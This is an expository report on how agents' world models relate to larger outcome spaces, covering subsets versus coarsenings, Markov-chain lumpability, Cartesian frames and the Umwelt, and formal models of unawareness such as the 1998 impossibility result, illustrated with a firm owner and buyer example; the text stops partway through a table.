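# Possible worlds in agents' models, and whether different agents' models share one outcome space

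## Worlds, events and models

Probability theory, decision theory and the logic of knowledge all represent an agent's uncertainty as a set of ways things might be. Probability textbooks call this set a sample space and decision theorists call it a state space; this report uses "outcome space" for both. Each member of the set is a world, meaning one way things might be, in as much detail as the space allows. A weather forecaster, an investor and a chess program each work with such a set, and their sets differ in what they leave out and in how finely they divide what they keep. Researchers in decision theory, game theory, epistemic logic (the formal study of knowledge and belief) and agent foundations (the study of what an agent is and how it can reason about surroundings that contain it) have separately encountered the problem of how these sets relate to one another and whether some larger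 space can contain them all.

### Outcome spaces, events and probabilities

The worlds in an outcome space must exclude one another and together exhaust the possibilities, so that afterwards one can identify exactly one as the world that occurred. For a coin toss, {heads, tails} meets both conditions. So does a larger space that also records the weather: heads and rain, heads and no rain, tails and rain, tails and no rain. In a lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare, the lecturer treats both spaces as legitimate. The lecturer prefers the smaller one because the rain is irrelevant, but would switch to the larger one to test a theory that the weather affects coins. The choice of space therefore depends on the question at hand as well as the two conditions.

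A space exhausts only the possibilities that its maker has included, which may not be all the possibilities there are. For example, a coin can land on its edge, but neither space has a world for that. Course notes from Grinnell College state the convention that an outcome nobody has put into the space is not under consideration.

The forum essay *Against Possible Worlds* objects that the word "world" invites people to imagine complete universes, down to whether a stranger on the far side of the globe is wearing a blue cap. Nobody can do that, and reasoning about a coin toss doesn't require it. The objection is fair against that picture, but it doesn't apply to the thin sense of the word, in which "heads" is a whole world of the two-member space. A harder case in the same essay is a distant digit of pi. Only one value is logically coherent, yet someone who has not computed the digit is uncertain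 about it. If a space includes both "odd" and "even", then "might be" has to mean "might be, for all the agent has worked out".

An event is a set of worlds. In the four-world coin space, "it is raining" is the event {heads and rain, tails and rain}. A proposition can be treated as the set of worlds in which it is true, and logical operations then become set operations. "And" gives the worlds that two events share, "or" gives the worlds in either or both, and "not" gives the worlds outside an event. A space with *n* worlds has 2ⁿ events, so the four-world space has sixteen, including the empty event and the whole space.

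The usual way to represent information is with a partition, which divides a space into non-overlapping events, called cells, that together cover it. An observer who can see the weather but not the coin divides the four worlds into a rain cell and a no-rain cell, and can tell which cell the actual world is in but not which world in that cell it is. In this representation, an agent knows an event at a given world if the whole cell containing that world lies inside the event. If it is raining, the observer knows that it is raining but not that the coin came up heads.

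A probability distribution gives each world a number between 0 and 1, with the numbers adding up to 1. An event's probability is the sum of the numbers given to its worlds. If the coin is fair, the chance of rain is 0.3 and the two are independent, then each of the two rain worlds gets 0.15 and each of the two dry ones gets 0.35. The event "heads" gets 0.15 + 0.35 = 0.5, the same as in the two-world space. *Probability Spaces* (Meyer, 2012) gives this definition for finite spaces and for infinite ones whose worlds can be listed in sequence; a continuous space needs a more elaborate one.

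### Maps between spaces

Comparing two spaces requires a map, which is a rule that sends each member of one set to exactly one member of another. A map is one-to-one if it never sends two members of the first set to the same member of the second, and onto if it reaches every member of the second set.

The coin gives an example of each. Erasing the weather sends "heads and rain" and "heads and no rain" both to "heads", and likewise for tails. This map from four worlds to two is onto, since it reaches both heads and tails, but it isn't one-to-one. In the other direction, we could send "heads" to "heads and no rain" and "tails" to "tails and no rain". That map is one-to-one but not onto, because it never reaches the rainy worlds. Unlike the erasing map, it also involves a choice, since we could just as well have sent "heads" to "heads and rain". A map that is both one-to-one and onto pairs each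 member of one set with exactly one member of the other, leaving none out. If it also preserves the sets' structure, mathematicians call it an isomorphism.

### What a world model is for

An agent's world model is its own outcome space, with whatever probabilities, dynamics or values the agent attaches to it. According to Dovetail's *World model*, a wiki page on agent foundations, the model's purpose is to let the agent predict the outcome of each action it could take. A driver at a fork will take only one road, but has to predict something about both to choose between them.

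Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, give this idea an exact form. Their environment has finitely many states, and the agent, which observes the state fully, acts step by step. The transition function gives the probability that state *s′* comes next if the agent takes action *a* in state *s*. A world model is any estimate of those probabilities whose error stays within a stated bound. They then prove that an agent's choices alone determine such a model, provided the agent is competent at goals with several stages. The method is to offer the agent either-or goals and see which alternative it goes for, since a competent agent's choice carries information about which alternative was likelier to succeed. Suppose the agent can handle chains of up to *n* sub-goals (*n* greater than 1), and always succeeds with at least 1 − δ times the best achievable probability.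 Then for a transition with true probability *p* the error is at most

√( 2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If an agent does at least half as well as the best possible one on chains of up to 101 sub-goals (*n* = 101, δ = ½), the error bound for a transition with probability ½ is 0.1. For a transition with probability 1/100, the bound is about 0.02, twice the probability itself, so an estimate of zero still falls within it. This is why Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent of limited skill or horizon need not have learned some rare transitions. The result does not cover agents that care only about the next step, because even perfect performance on such goals puts no useful bound on the probabilities.

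A model can be incomplete and still good enough for its purpose, and sometimes the modeller leaves things out deliberately. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, gives the example of a model of the atmosphere, which captures the aspects that matter for forecasting the weather and need not reproduce the rest. Zhu adds that different models may cover different components of the world at different levels of abstraction.

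Other omissions are unavoidable. The survey *Embedded Agency* (2019) contrasts two imaginary agents. Alexei plays a video game and can hold in his head every game that it might turn out to be. Emmy lives inside the environment that she is trying to change. She is smaller than the environment, so she cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. She is also part of it, so a complete model would have to include her and the model itself. Emmy's hypotheses therefore do not include the true world in full detail. Much of the theory of learning by updating probabilities assumes that the learner's hypotheses do include the true world. This assumption is called realizability, and some of the theory's guarantees no longer hold without it.

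Dovetail rejects isomorphism as the definition of a model because an agent typically couldn't have a perfect copy of the world in its mind. It also rejects homomorphism (a map that preserves structure but may merge things) as usually too strict, because a model should be allowed to be somewhat wrong. A definition then needs a measure of error, which might be a single number, or only a partial ordering if some models are wrong in ways that can't be compared.

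### The owner and the buyer

A small example shows two models of just that kind. It comes from Schipper (2014), in *Awareness*, a survey of formal work on unawareness, and goes back to a 2006 paper by Heifetz, Meier and Schipper. A firm is worth $100 a share. A lawsuit would take $20 off that value, and an innovation, a novel use for the firm's product, would add $20. Either may happen or not, which makes four worlds. If the two effects simply add up, the values are these:

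| World | Lawsuit? | Innovation? | Value per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit only | yes | no | $80 |
| Neither | no | no | $100 |
| Both | yes | yes | $100 |
| Innovation only | no | yes | $120 |

The event "there is a lawsuit" contains the first and third worlds. The rule that assigns each world its value maps the worlds onto the set {80, 100, 120}. This map is not one-to-one, so somebody who learned only that the share was worth $100 could not tell whether a lawsuit and a discovery had offset each other or neither had happened.

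The firm has an owner and a potential buyer. The owner has thought of the lawsuit but never of the innovation, while the buyer has thought of the innovation but never of the lawsuit. Neither knows whether the event they have thought of will happen. So the owner's model has two worlds, in which the firm is worth $80 and $100, and the buyer's model has two worlds, in which it is worth $100 and $120.

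The owner is uncertain about the lawsuit. His model has a world with it and a world without it, and he can divide his probability between them. If he thinks them equally likely, he expects the share to be worth $90. But he has no opinion about the innovation, not even that it is unlikely. This is unawareness, which Schipper describes as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information.

Each party also knows something about the other. The owner knows that the buyer is unaware of the lawsuit, and the buyer knows that the owner is unaware of the innovation. But the owner cannot credit the buyer with thinking about an innovation that he has never thought of himself. The model that he attributes to her therefore has a single world, in which the firm is just the firm at $100 a share, and she attributes the same one-world model to him. Both are mistaken about each other, although neither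 has made an error of reasoning. (Schipper's own question about the pair is whether they will trade.)

### The modeller's space and the agent's own

The four-row table belongs to the person telling the story, not to anyone in it. Schipper distinguishes states as "objective" descriptions in the eyes of an analyst from states as "subjective" descriptions in the mind of an agent. If we showed the buyer the table, she would read the word "lawsuit" and presumably become aware of lawsuits, and the table would no longer describe her. To write down her own view, we have to erase everything that involves the lawsuit, which leaves two worlds.

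Formal models of unawareness differ in whether they use one space of states or several. Fagin and Halpern's 1988 framework uses one set of states and gives each agent a list of the sentences it is aware of. *Implicit Knowledge in Unawareness Structures* (2023) treats this framework as best understood from an outside modeller's perspective. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper use several spaces, some richer than others, and one can read parts of their structure as the agents' own views.

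The modeller's space is larger than the owner's or the buyer's, but it is still incomplete. Schipper's table, for example, has no world in which the factory burns down. Someone else could double the number of worlds by including whether there is a fire. Their space would then be larger than Schipper's in roughly the way that Schipper's is larger than the buyer's.

### Three questions about a larger space

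An agent's model might relate to a larger space in more than one way. The owner's world "lawsuit", for example, could correspond to one row of the table or to two. He has never considered an innovation, so one might say that he pictures the firm without one, and that his world is the row "lawsuit only". One might equally say that his world does not specify whether there is an innovation, and so covers both rows with a lawsuit. The two readings require different kinds of map, and it is not obvious that any fact about the owner determines which is right.

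A further question is whether one space can hold every agent's model. The table has room for both the owner's model and the buyer's, but its author decided in advance what each of them had in mind. The answer matters in practice. *Partial Awareness* (2018) considers the sale of a computer that may be of either of two kinds. If buyer and seller agree on the two possible states, an enforceable contract can protect the buyer even though the seller knows more than she does. A buyer who cannot articulate the difference between the states cannot ask for that protection. Such contracts rely on common knowledge of the state space, meaning that each party knows what it is, knows that the other knows, and so on.

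An agent that has such a space may be able to rule out some of its worlds by learning something or by acting. The owner may learn from a court filing which rows of the table are still possible. He may be able to rule out some rows himself by settling with the plaintiff before the case begins, though no decision of his will produce a discovery. He also has to be able to work through the worlds, and their number doubles with each yes-or-no contingency. Two contingencies make four worlds, ten make 1,024, and thirty make more than a billion.

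## A model as a subset of worlds and as a coarsening of worlds

An agent's model can be smaller than another outcome space because the agent has ruled out some of that space's worlds, or because it doesn't distinguish between some of them. A forecaster who is certain that it won't snow tomorrow has ruled out the snowy worlds. A forecaster who predicts only "wet" or "dry" has merged the snowy worlds with the rainy ones without ruling any out. The phrase "part of a larger space" could describe either relation, and the two have different consequences.

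### Ruling worlds out and merging them

The philosophers Jaakko Hintikka and Robert Stalnaker both described belief as ruling out worlds. An agent's state of belief is, for them, the set of worlds compatible with everything the agent believes, and the agent believes a proposition if it is true in every world in that set. As the agent comes to believe more, the set shrinks, but the remaining worlds are as detailed as before.

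If the agent's model *M* is a subset of the larger space *W*, a map sends each world in *M* to the world in *W* that it stands for. This map is one-to-one but usually not onto, because it never reaches the worlds the agent has ruled out. A one-to-one map that also preserves some stated structure, such as which worlds contain a lawsuit, is an embedding.

If the model merges worlds, the map goes the other way, from *W* to *M*, and sends each fine world to the coarse world that covers it. This map, called a coarsening, is onto but not one-to-one. The fibre of a coarse world is the set of fine worlds sent to it, and the fibres partition *W*. For the forecaster who predicts only "wet" or "dry", the fibre of "wet" contains every rainy or snowy world. She does not mean any single one of these worlds by "wet", so her model does not determine a map from *M* to *W*.

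An agent's model can also be both a subset and a coarsening. In *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness*, Dietrich (2018) defines an agent's state space as a partition of some set of "objective" states, and this set need not contain all of them. In his example, a planner has to choose a site for a nuclear power plant on an island. If the planner hasn't foreseen a tsunami, some states are missing from his space. If he has foreseen one but hasn't asked where it would come from, he has a single state where a finer space has four, one for each compass direction. In one of Dietrich's illustrations, the agent merges two of four objective states, keeps a third as it is and leaves out the fourth.

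In this mixed case, a coarsening maps a subset *S* of *W* onto *M*. The two pure cases are its extremes. The model is a subset if each element of *M* comes from just one world in *S*, and a coarsening if *S* is all of *W*.

Agents need not think in sets. Dietrich points out that somebody may conceive of "having close friends" as a single, unanalysed outcome, with no idea how many finer outcomes it covers. The fibres are part of the outside modeller's description of the agent.

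### The owner's two worlds among the four

In the firm example, the owner, who has never thought of the innovation, has a model with two worlds: "lawsuit", at $80 a share, and "no lawsuit", at $100. The modeller's space has four worlds. If the owner's model is a subset of that space, his "lawsuit" world must correspond to one of the two worlds with a lawsuit, and his "no lawsuit" world to one of the two without. This gives 2 × 2 = 4 possible embeddings.

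| "Lawsuit" goes to | "No lawsuit" goes to | Values of those two worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit only | Neither | $80 and $100 |
| Lawsuit only | Innovation only | $80 and $120 |
| Both | Neither | $100 and $100 |
| Both | Innovation only | $100 and $120 |

Only the embedding in the top row gives the owner's values. Whether it is the only one that qualifies depends on how much structure an embedding has to preserve. If we dropped the requirement about lawsuits and asked only for the right values, two of the twelve one-to-one maps would qualify, because "both" is also worth $100. One of these would send the owner's "no lawsuit" to a world with a lawsuit. If we kept the requirement about lawsuits but treated the values as utilities, three of the four embeddings would qualify. Decision theorists usually regard the zero point and the unit of a utility scale as arbitrary, so with only two unequal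 values, an embedding would have to preserve only which is higher.

The embedding in the top row has a worse problem. It limits the owner to the two worlds without innovation. Since there is no innovation in either, Hintikka and Stalnaker's account implies that he believes there will be none, even though he has no opinion about innovation.

Suppose, by contrast, that the owner has thought about a fire at the factory and dismissed it. Adding fire to the modeller's space gives eight worlds, and deleting the four with a fire describes the owner correctly. If asked whether there would be a fire, he would say no, but if asked about the innovation, he would be considering it for the first time. The subset view represents the dismissed fire and the unimagined innovation in the same way. It may still predict the prices he would accept, since he prices the firm as though there would be no innovation,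 but it is wrong about what he believes.

A coarsening avoids the false belief. The fibre of "lawsuit" contains "lawsuit only" and "both", and the fibre of "no lawsuit" contains "neither" and "innovation only". An event in the larger space has a counterpart in the owner's model only if it is a union of fibres. Four of the sixteen events qualify: the empty event, "lawsuit", "no lawsuit" and the whole space. "There is an innovation" contains just one of the two worlds in each fibre, so his model has no corresponding event for him to believe or disbelieve.

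But now the owner's values of $80 and $100 are wrong. The fibre of "lawsuit" contains worlds worth $80 and $100, and the fibre of "no lawsuit" contains worlds worth $100 and $120. If the innovation has probability *q*, independent of the lawsuit, the average values are 80 + 20*q* and 100 + 20*q* dollars. With an even chance, for example, they are $90 and $110. They match the owner's values only when *q* is zero, which amounts to ruling the innovation out. The averages differ by $20 whatever *q* is, so the owner correctly judges what the lawsuit would cost him even though he misjudges what his firm is worth.

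Dietrich mentions other ways to value a coarse world, such as taking the lowest value in the set, the highest, or the midpoint between them. The lowest values in the owner's two fibres are $80 and $100, which match his own values. The buyer has thought only of the innovation, so her fibres are {80, 100} and {100, 120}, and her own values of $100 and $120 are the highest in each. To get both parties right, we would have to say that the owner assumes the worst as a rule and the buyer assumes the best. Neither does, because the owner has simply left out a piece of good news and the buyer a piece of bad news.

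### What has to carry over

Considered only as a map, a coarsening is well defined if it sends each fine world to exactly one coarse world and every coarse world has at least one fine world sent to it. A model can fail to meet even these conditions. For example, someone who has not computed a distant digit of pi may have a model with two worlds, one where the digit is odd and one where it is even. If *W* contains only logically coherent worlds, no world in *W* maps to one of these two, so the model is neither a subset of *W* nor a coarsening of it.

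Models also include probabilities, values and dynamics, each with its own condition for carrying over between fine and coarse models. The probability of a coarse world is the sum of the probabilities of the fine worlds in its fibre. If the modeller gives each of the four worlds a probability of ¼, the owner's two worlds get ½ each. The fine probabilities can't be recovered from the coarse ones. If the owner gives "lawsuit" a probability of ½, any division of that ½ between "lawsuit only" and "both" is consistent with his model.

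A subset does give a definite answer in the reverse direction, from coarse to fine, because every world outside the subset gets probability zero. But under the standard rule for learning from evidence, a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the agent observes, so an owner we described this way could never come to expect an innovation. To go from fine to coarse, we delete the worlds outside the subset and rescale the remaining probabilities, which works only if they don't add up to zero.

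Values carry over from worlds to coarse outcomes without further assumptions only when all the worlds in a fibre have the same value. Otherwise the values have to be averaged, with weights that must come from the finer space. Dietrich calls an agent "classical" if the values of its coarse outcomes are such averages. He offers this as a benchmark but doubts that it is realistic, since an agent with limited awareness could hardly calculate averages over outcomes it doesn't conceive of.

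In decision theory, an action is a rule that assigns an outcome to each state. An agent can therefore represent an action only if the fine states it merges lead to outcomes it also merges. In one of Dietrich's examples, an action makes the agent rich if a coin lands heads and poor if it lands tails, and may also cause illness if the weather is cold. An agent whose model has two coin states and two levels of wealth can represent this action as "rich if heads, poor if tails", which leaves out the illness even though the agent would presumably care about it. If the model keeps both levels of wealth but merges heads and tails into one state, the agent can't represent the action, because it leads to riches in part of that state and to poverty in the rest.

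### Lumpability

When the worlds are states of a process, a coarsening also has to fit how the states change. *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (Atay, Banisch and colleagues, 2016) compares two routes from a fine state today to a coarse state tomorrow. One route runs the fine process for a step and then merges states. The other merges first and then applies a rule to the coarse state. If some coarse rule makes the two routes always agree, the coarse description is closed, meaning that one can predict its future without returning to the fine states.

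For a Markov chain, a process in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present one, John Kemeny and Laurie Snell gave an exact test. Divide the states into groups. The merged process is a Markov chain whatever the starting probabilities if and only if, for every pair of groups *A* and *B*, all the states in *A* have the same total probability of moving into *B*. A chain that passes is lumpable with respect to that grouping. Atay and colleagues illustrate the test with Kemeny and Snell's weather in the Land of Oz:

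| Today | Sun tomorrow | Rain tomorrow | Snow tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| Rain | ¼ | ½ | ¼ |
| Snow | ¼ | ¼ | ½ |

Rain and snow can be merged into one state, "bad weather", because each is followed by nice weather with probability ¼ and by more bad weather with probability ¾. The coarse chain then has two states, nice and bad weather, and nice weather is always followed by bad.

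Merging sun and rain into "no snow" fails the test because the chance of snow tomorrow is ½ after sun but ¼ after rain, so "no snow" has no single chance of turning into snow. If it snowed yesterday but not today, sun and rain are equally likely today, and the chance of snow tomorrow is ½ × ½ + ½ × ¼ = 0.375. If the last snow was two days ago, today's weather is four times as likely to be rain as sun, because sun never follows sun in Oz, and the chance of snow tomorrow falls to 0.3. Somebody who records only "snow" and "no snow" would therefore have to remember how long ago it last snowed to predict as well as possible. Merging sun and snow fails for the same reason, so only one of the three possible mergers of two states works, that of rain and snow.

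*State symmetries in matrices and vectors on finite state spaces* distinguishes strong lumpability, in which the merged process is a Markov chain for every set of starting probabilities, from weak lumpability, which requires this for at least one set. "Snow" and "no snow" fail even the weak version, because the figures 0.375 and 0.3 are the same whatever the starting probabilities. Merging states typically destroys the Markov property, according to *Characterization of Exponential Families of Lumpable Stochastic Matrices* (2024).

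Sometimes a slightly finer grouping repairs the failure. Atay and colleagues consider 100 individuals who each hold one of two opinions. At each step, one member of a randomly chosen pair adopts the other's opinion or, with some fixed probability, the opposite one. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible configurations. If all pairs are equally likely, it is enough to count the people who hold the first opinion, which gives 101 coarse states. If the population consists of two communities of 50 that interact more within themselves than with each other, this count no longer suffices, because the probabilities of the next change depend on how the opinions are split between the communities. Counting separately in each community gives 51 × 51 = 2,601 states and restores the Markov property. So how coarse a good model can be depends on the process as well as on the modeller's interests. Atay and colleagues also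 allow for descriptions that are only approximately closed, and propose measuring the largest gap between the results of the two routes.

For a subset, the condition is that the process must never leave it. In Oz no smaller set of states meets this condition, because every kind of weather eventually leads to every other. A model with only rain and snow, for example, has no state for the sunny days that will follow.

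### Ways back from coarse to fine

Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, use coarsenings to move between descriptions of a single decision. A Cartesian frame is a table with a row for each of the agent's options and a column for each state of the environment. Each cell contains the world that results. One of their examples concerns a snack:

| | Only oranges | Only apples | Oranges and chocolate | Apples and chocolate |
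|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for chocolate | orange | apple | chocolate | chocolate |
| Don't ask | orange | apple | orange | apple |

Here *W* is {apple, orange, chocolate}. The agent likes chocolate better than fruit and likes the two fruits equally. Garrabrant and colleagues define a coarse space *V* = {2, 3} of levels of enjoyment, and a map *p* from *W* onto *V* that sends apple and orange to 2 and chocolate to 3. Applying *p* to every cell turns the top row into 2, 2, 3, 3 and the bottom row into 2, 2, 2, 2. The two fruit-only columns are now duplicates, as are the two columns with chocolate, and deleting the duplicates leaves a table with two columns. The choice is the same, but the table no longer records which fruit the agent gets. (Coarsening a table can also change which events count as observable for the agent.)

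The framework has a separate operation for ruling out possibilities, which Garrabrant and colleagues call "Assume", and it deletes columns. If the agent assumes that there is no chocolate, the two right-hand columns disappear and the table no longer contains the world "chocolate", but apples and oranges remain distinct.

Going back from *V* to *W* means choosing, for each coarse world, one fine world from its fibre. The coarse world 3 can go only to chocolate, but 2 can go to apple or orange, so there are two ways back. In the firm example, each of the owner's two worlds has a fibre of two, so there are four ways back, which are the four embeddings in the earlier table. An embedding that preserves the facts about the lawsuit is therefore a coarsening plus a choice of one fine world from each fibre. What the owner means by "lawsuit" determines the coarsening, but nothing he has thought about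 determines the choice. The number of ways back is the product of the fibre sizes. If the owner had overlooked ten yes-or-no contingencies, each of his two worlds would have a fibre of 1,024, and there would be 1,048,576 ways back.

Garrabrant and colleagues avoid choosing a way back by assigning the choice to the environment. Each column of the refined table combines a coarse column with one of the ways back. The coarse snack table has two columns and there are two ways back, so the refined table has four columns, which in this case reproduce the original table. If the shop had never stocked oranges, the original table would have had only two columns, "only apples" and "apples and chocolate", but the coarse table would have been the same, so the refined table would still have had four. *Functors and Coarse Worlds*, a forum post in Garrabrant's series on the framework, proves that refining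 a coarse table in this way and then coarsening it again always gives back the coarse table, apart from duplicate columns. The oranges example shows that coarsening a table and then refining it doesn't always give back the original.

### The distinctions an agent can draw

In the examples so far, someone outside the agent decided which worlds to merge. Ay and Löhr (2015), in *The Umwelt of an Embodied Agent*, derive the merging from the agent's own sensors and actions. "Umwelt" is the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's word for the aspects of the world that affect an animal and that it can affect. A bee's Umwelt contains only a few of the things a person would notice in the same meadow.

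Ay and Löhr start with the world as an outside observer would describe it. Each state of that world and sequence of actions determine a probability distribution over the sequences of sensor readings that the agent would receive. Two states are equivalent if these distributions are the same for every sequence of actions, so that nothing the agent could do would help it tell which of the two it had started from. The equivalence classes are the worlds of the Umwelt. For infinite spaces, Ay and Löhr work with the collection of events that the agent can distinguish, because a partition may carry less information than this collection. They require the collection to be a σ-algebra, meaning that it contains the empty event, the complement of each of its members, and the union of any sequence of its members. In a finite space, it consists of all unions of equivalence classes.

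The definition leaves less to the modeller's taste than the earlier coarsenings did. But the Umwelt is not always closed in the sense of the previous discussion, as Ay and Löhr show with five states and an agent that can only watch:

| State | Sensor reading | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 1, evenly | 2 or 3, evenly |
| 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 or 1, evenly | 4 |
| 5 | 0 or 1, evenly | 5 |

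An agent that starts in state 4 or 5 sees a sequence of fair coin tosses. So does an agent that starts in state 1, because it moves at random to either the state that always shows 0 or the one that always shows 1. The agent therefore can't distinguish states 1, 4 and 5, and its Umwelt has three worlds: {1, 4, 5}, {2} and {3}. This grouping fails Kemeny and Snell's test, since the process always leaves the merged group from state 1 and never leaves it from state 4. The coarsest grouping that fits both the readings and the true dynamics separates state 1 from states 4 and 5. Finding that grouping requires knowing the true dynamics, which the agent could not learn from its readings however long it watched.

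Ay and Löhr then prove that the agent can use substitute dynamics in place of the true ones. Under technical conditions that every finite world meets, there is always a substitute that produces the same readings for every sequence of actions and makes the Umwelt closed. In the example, one can let state 1 behave like state 4, so that the merged world {1, 4, 5} never changes. One can also let states 4 and 5 behave like state 1, so that the merged world always gives way to {2} or {3} and then returns. The readings are fair coin tosses either way. The outside observer's description therefore determines the set of coarse worlds but not how they succeed one another. Both substitutes are perfect models of everything the agent could observe, although neither is true of the five states.

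The Umwelt consists of the distinctions an agent could draw, which may be many more than it does draw. If the firm announced an innovation, the owner could read about it in a newspaper. His senses can therefore separate all four of the modeller's worlds, but his model has only two. Ay and Löhr's definition limits how fine a model his senses could support, but doesn't determine which model he has.

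### Whether every model is a subset

The claim that every model is a subset of the larger space is close to trivial if it concerns only the number of worlds, because any finite model can be placed one-to-one in any space with at least as many worlds. The claim becomes informative when the placement must preserve more than the number of worlds. The owner's model can still be placed in the modeller's space with its facts and values preserved, but only by attributing to him a belief about innovations that he doesn't hold.

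The two-state model of the weather in Oz is a clearer counterexample because it is entirely accurate. In it, nice weather turns into bad weather with probability 1. None of the three original states leads to any other single state with a probability above ½, so no pair of them behaves like "nice" and "bad". Since no embedding of the model preserves its dynamics, it is a coarsening and cannot be a subset.

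One could keep the claim by treating the model's worlds as events in the larger space. "Bad weather" is then the event {rain, snow}, and a model is a set of non-overlapping events. This is Dietrich's partition of a subset, and it covers every model whose worlds all have non-empty fibres. But it differs from the Hintikka–Stalnaker picture, in which the members of the set are fully detailed worlds and an agent disbelieves whatever is false in all of them.

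Another way to save the claim is to add less detailed worlds, such as "lawsuit, innovation unspecified", to the larger space, so that it contains the owner's two worlds. But the worlds in an outcome space have to exclude one another, and "lawsuit, innovation unspecified" does not exclude "both". Adding their probabilities would count "both" twice. Some formal models of unawareness avoid this by keeping the less detailed worlds in separate spaces, ordered by how much each space can express.

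## Possibilities an agent has not thought of

The firm's owner knows that he doesn't know whether there will be a lawsuit, but he can't know this about the innovation, because he has never thought of it. Formal work on unawareness starts from this difference. Many economists hold that a single space of worlds cannot represent it. Their critics attribute this difficulty to the conditions that theorists place on unawareness.

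### Knowing that one doesn't know

In a model with a single outcome space *S*, *P*(*w*) is the set of worlds that the agent considers possible when *w* is the actual world. The knowledge operator *K* maps an event *E* to *K*(*E*), the set of worlds *w* for which *P*(*w*) lies inside *E*. These are the worlds where the agent knows *E*. ¬*E* is the set of worlds outside *E*, so ¬*K*(*E*) is the event that the agent doesn't know *E*, and *K*¬*K*(*E*) is the event that it knows that it doesn't know *E*.

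If the sets *P*(*w*) form a partition, an agent that doesn't know an event always knows that it doesn't, because it lacks that knowledge at every world in its cell. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, describe someone who has a house built without foreseeing that city regulations will rule out the driveway he wants. He doesn't know about the regulations, but it would be absurd to say he knows that he doesn't.

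An obvious remedy is to allow possibility sets that don't form a partition. Dekel and colleagues try this out on Sherlock Holmes's friend Watson, in a house where the dog would bark at a human intruder and the cat would howl at a canine one:

| World | What Watson hears | Worlds he considers possible |
|---|---|---|
| Human intruder | barking | human intruder |
| Dog intruder | howling | dog intruder |
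| No intruder | nothing | all three |

On a silent night Watson could work out from the silence that nobody has come in, but he misses its significance. Let *E* be the event that there is a human intruder. Watson knows *E* only when the dog barks, and he knows that he doesn't know *E* only when the cat howls. On the silent night, then, he neither knows *E* nor knows that he doesn't know it. Salvatore Modica and Aldo Rustichini had defined unawareness as exactly this combination, so by their definition Watson is unaware of *E* on the silent night.

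The trouble concerns what Watson knows about his own unawareness. "Watson is unaware of *E*" is true only in the world without an intruder. Watson never knows that he is unaware of *E*, because he never narrows the possibilities down to that world. Since he lacks this knowledge in every world, and he knows whatever is true in every world, he knows that he doesn't know he is unaware of *E*. This makes him aware of his own unawareness of human intruders. Dekel and colleagues find it plausible that a person might know there is something he is unaware of, but unreasonable that he should be aware of exactly which event it is.

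### The 1998 impossibility result

Dekel and colleagues then stopped trying to define unawareness in terms of knowledge. They allowed any operator *U*, where *U*(*E*) is the event that the agent is unaware of *E*, and imposed conditions on it. In Schipper's presentation there are four:

- Plausibility: an agent that is unaware of *E* doesn't know *E*, and doesn't know that it doesn't know *E*. In symbols, *U*(*E*) ⊆ ¬*K*(*E*) ∩ ¬*K*¬*K*(*E*).
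- KU-introspection: the agent never knows that it is unaware of *E*, so *KU*(*E*) is empty.
- AU-reflection: an agent that is unaware of *E* is also unaware of being unaware of *E*, so *U*(*E*) ⊆ *UU*(*E*).
- Necessitation: the agent always knows the whole space, so *K*(*S*) = *S*.

The proof that no agent meeting these conditions is ever unaware of anything takes one line:

*U*(*E*) ⊆ *UU*(*E*) ⊆ ¬*K*¬*KU*(*E*) = ¬*K*(*S*) = ∅.

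Suppose the owner is unaware of the innovation. By AU-reflection, he is also unaware that he is unaware of it. Plausibility, applied to this second unawareness, implies that he doesn't know that he doesn't know that he is unaware of the innovation. But by KU-introspection, there is no world in which he knows that he is unaware of it, so the event "he doesn't know that he is unaware of it" is all of *S*. By necessitation, he knows *S*. He would then both know and not know the same event, so there is no world in which he is unaware of the innovation.

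Even without necessitation, which looks like the weakest of the four conditions, the other three imply that *U*(*E*) ⊆ ¬*K*(*S*) for every *E*, so an agent that is unaware of anything at some world does not know *S* there. The 1998 paper derives two further results from this. The first assumes that an agent that knows an event also knows whatever the event implies. An agent that knows anything then knows *S*, and so is aware of everything. The second assumes a weaker form of necessitation, that an agent aware of a proposition knows at least some tautology about it, such as that it implies itself. A tautology is true in every world, so an agent that knows one knows *S*, and the agent is therefore aware either of everything or of nothing.

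Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, draws the opposite conclusion. Rathke argues that necessitation can't be used to refute the standard model, since an agent with real gaps in its awareness violates it, and that a revised version of the condition leaves room for unawareness. But the inclusion above still applies to any such repair that keeps the other three conditions and a standard space. "There is a lawsuit or there isn't" is true in every world, so it is the event *S*. Under such a repair, an owner who was unaware of innovations would therefore not know even that there either is or isn't a lawsuit, although he has thought about lawsuits at length.

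The result holds because, in a single space, "there is a lawsuit or there isn't" and "there is an innovation or there isn't" are the same event. The owner knows the first sentence is true and has never considered the second, but an operator on events can't treat them differently. Dekel and colleagues trace the problem to two assumptions behind standard models. The first, which they call event-sufficiency, is that whether an agent knows or is aware of a fact depends only on the set of worlds in which the fact is true. The second, "real states", is that every state in the model is a real possibility, rather than something the modeller has added to describe how the agent perceives the possibilities.

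### Real and subjective states

Fritz and Lederman (2016), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, accept that the 1998 proof is valid but reject its premise that the conditions on unawareness hold at every state in the model. They call a state real if it represents a situation that the modeller wants to make predictions about, and subjective if the modeller needs it to specify what the agent knows or is aware of at a real state. A state can be both, but it needn't be. Suppose an analyst is studying rational players who don't believe one another to be rational. The analyst has to include states with irrational players to describe these beliefs, without predicting that anybody will behave irrationally.

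Dekel and colleagues had themselves suggested models with subjective states where the law of excluded middle fails, that is, where "*p* or not *p*" may not be true. Fritz and Lederman reply that if even logic can fail at such states, it is arbitrary to insist on the three conditions on unawareness there. Their own models keep classical logic everywhere and require the conditions only at real states. One of them has four states, of which we can treat state 1 as the real one:

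| State | States the agent considers possible | Finest events the agent is aware of |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | {1}, {2, 3, 4} |
| 2 | 2 | {1}, {2}, {3, 4} |
| 3 | 3 | {1}, {3}, {2, 4} |
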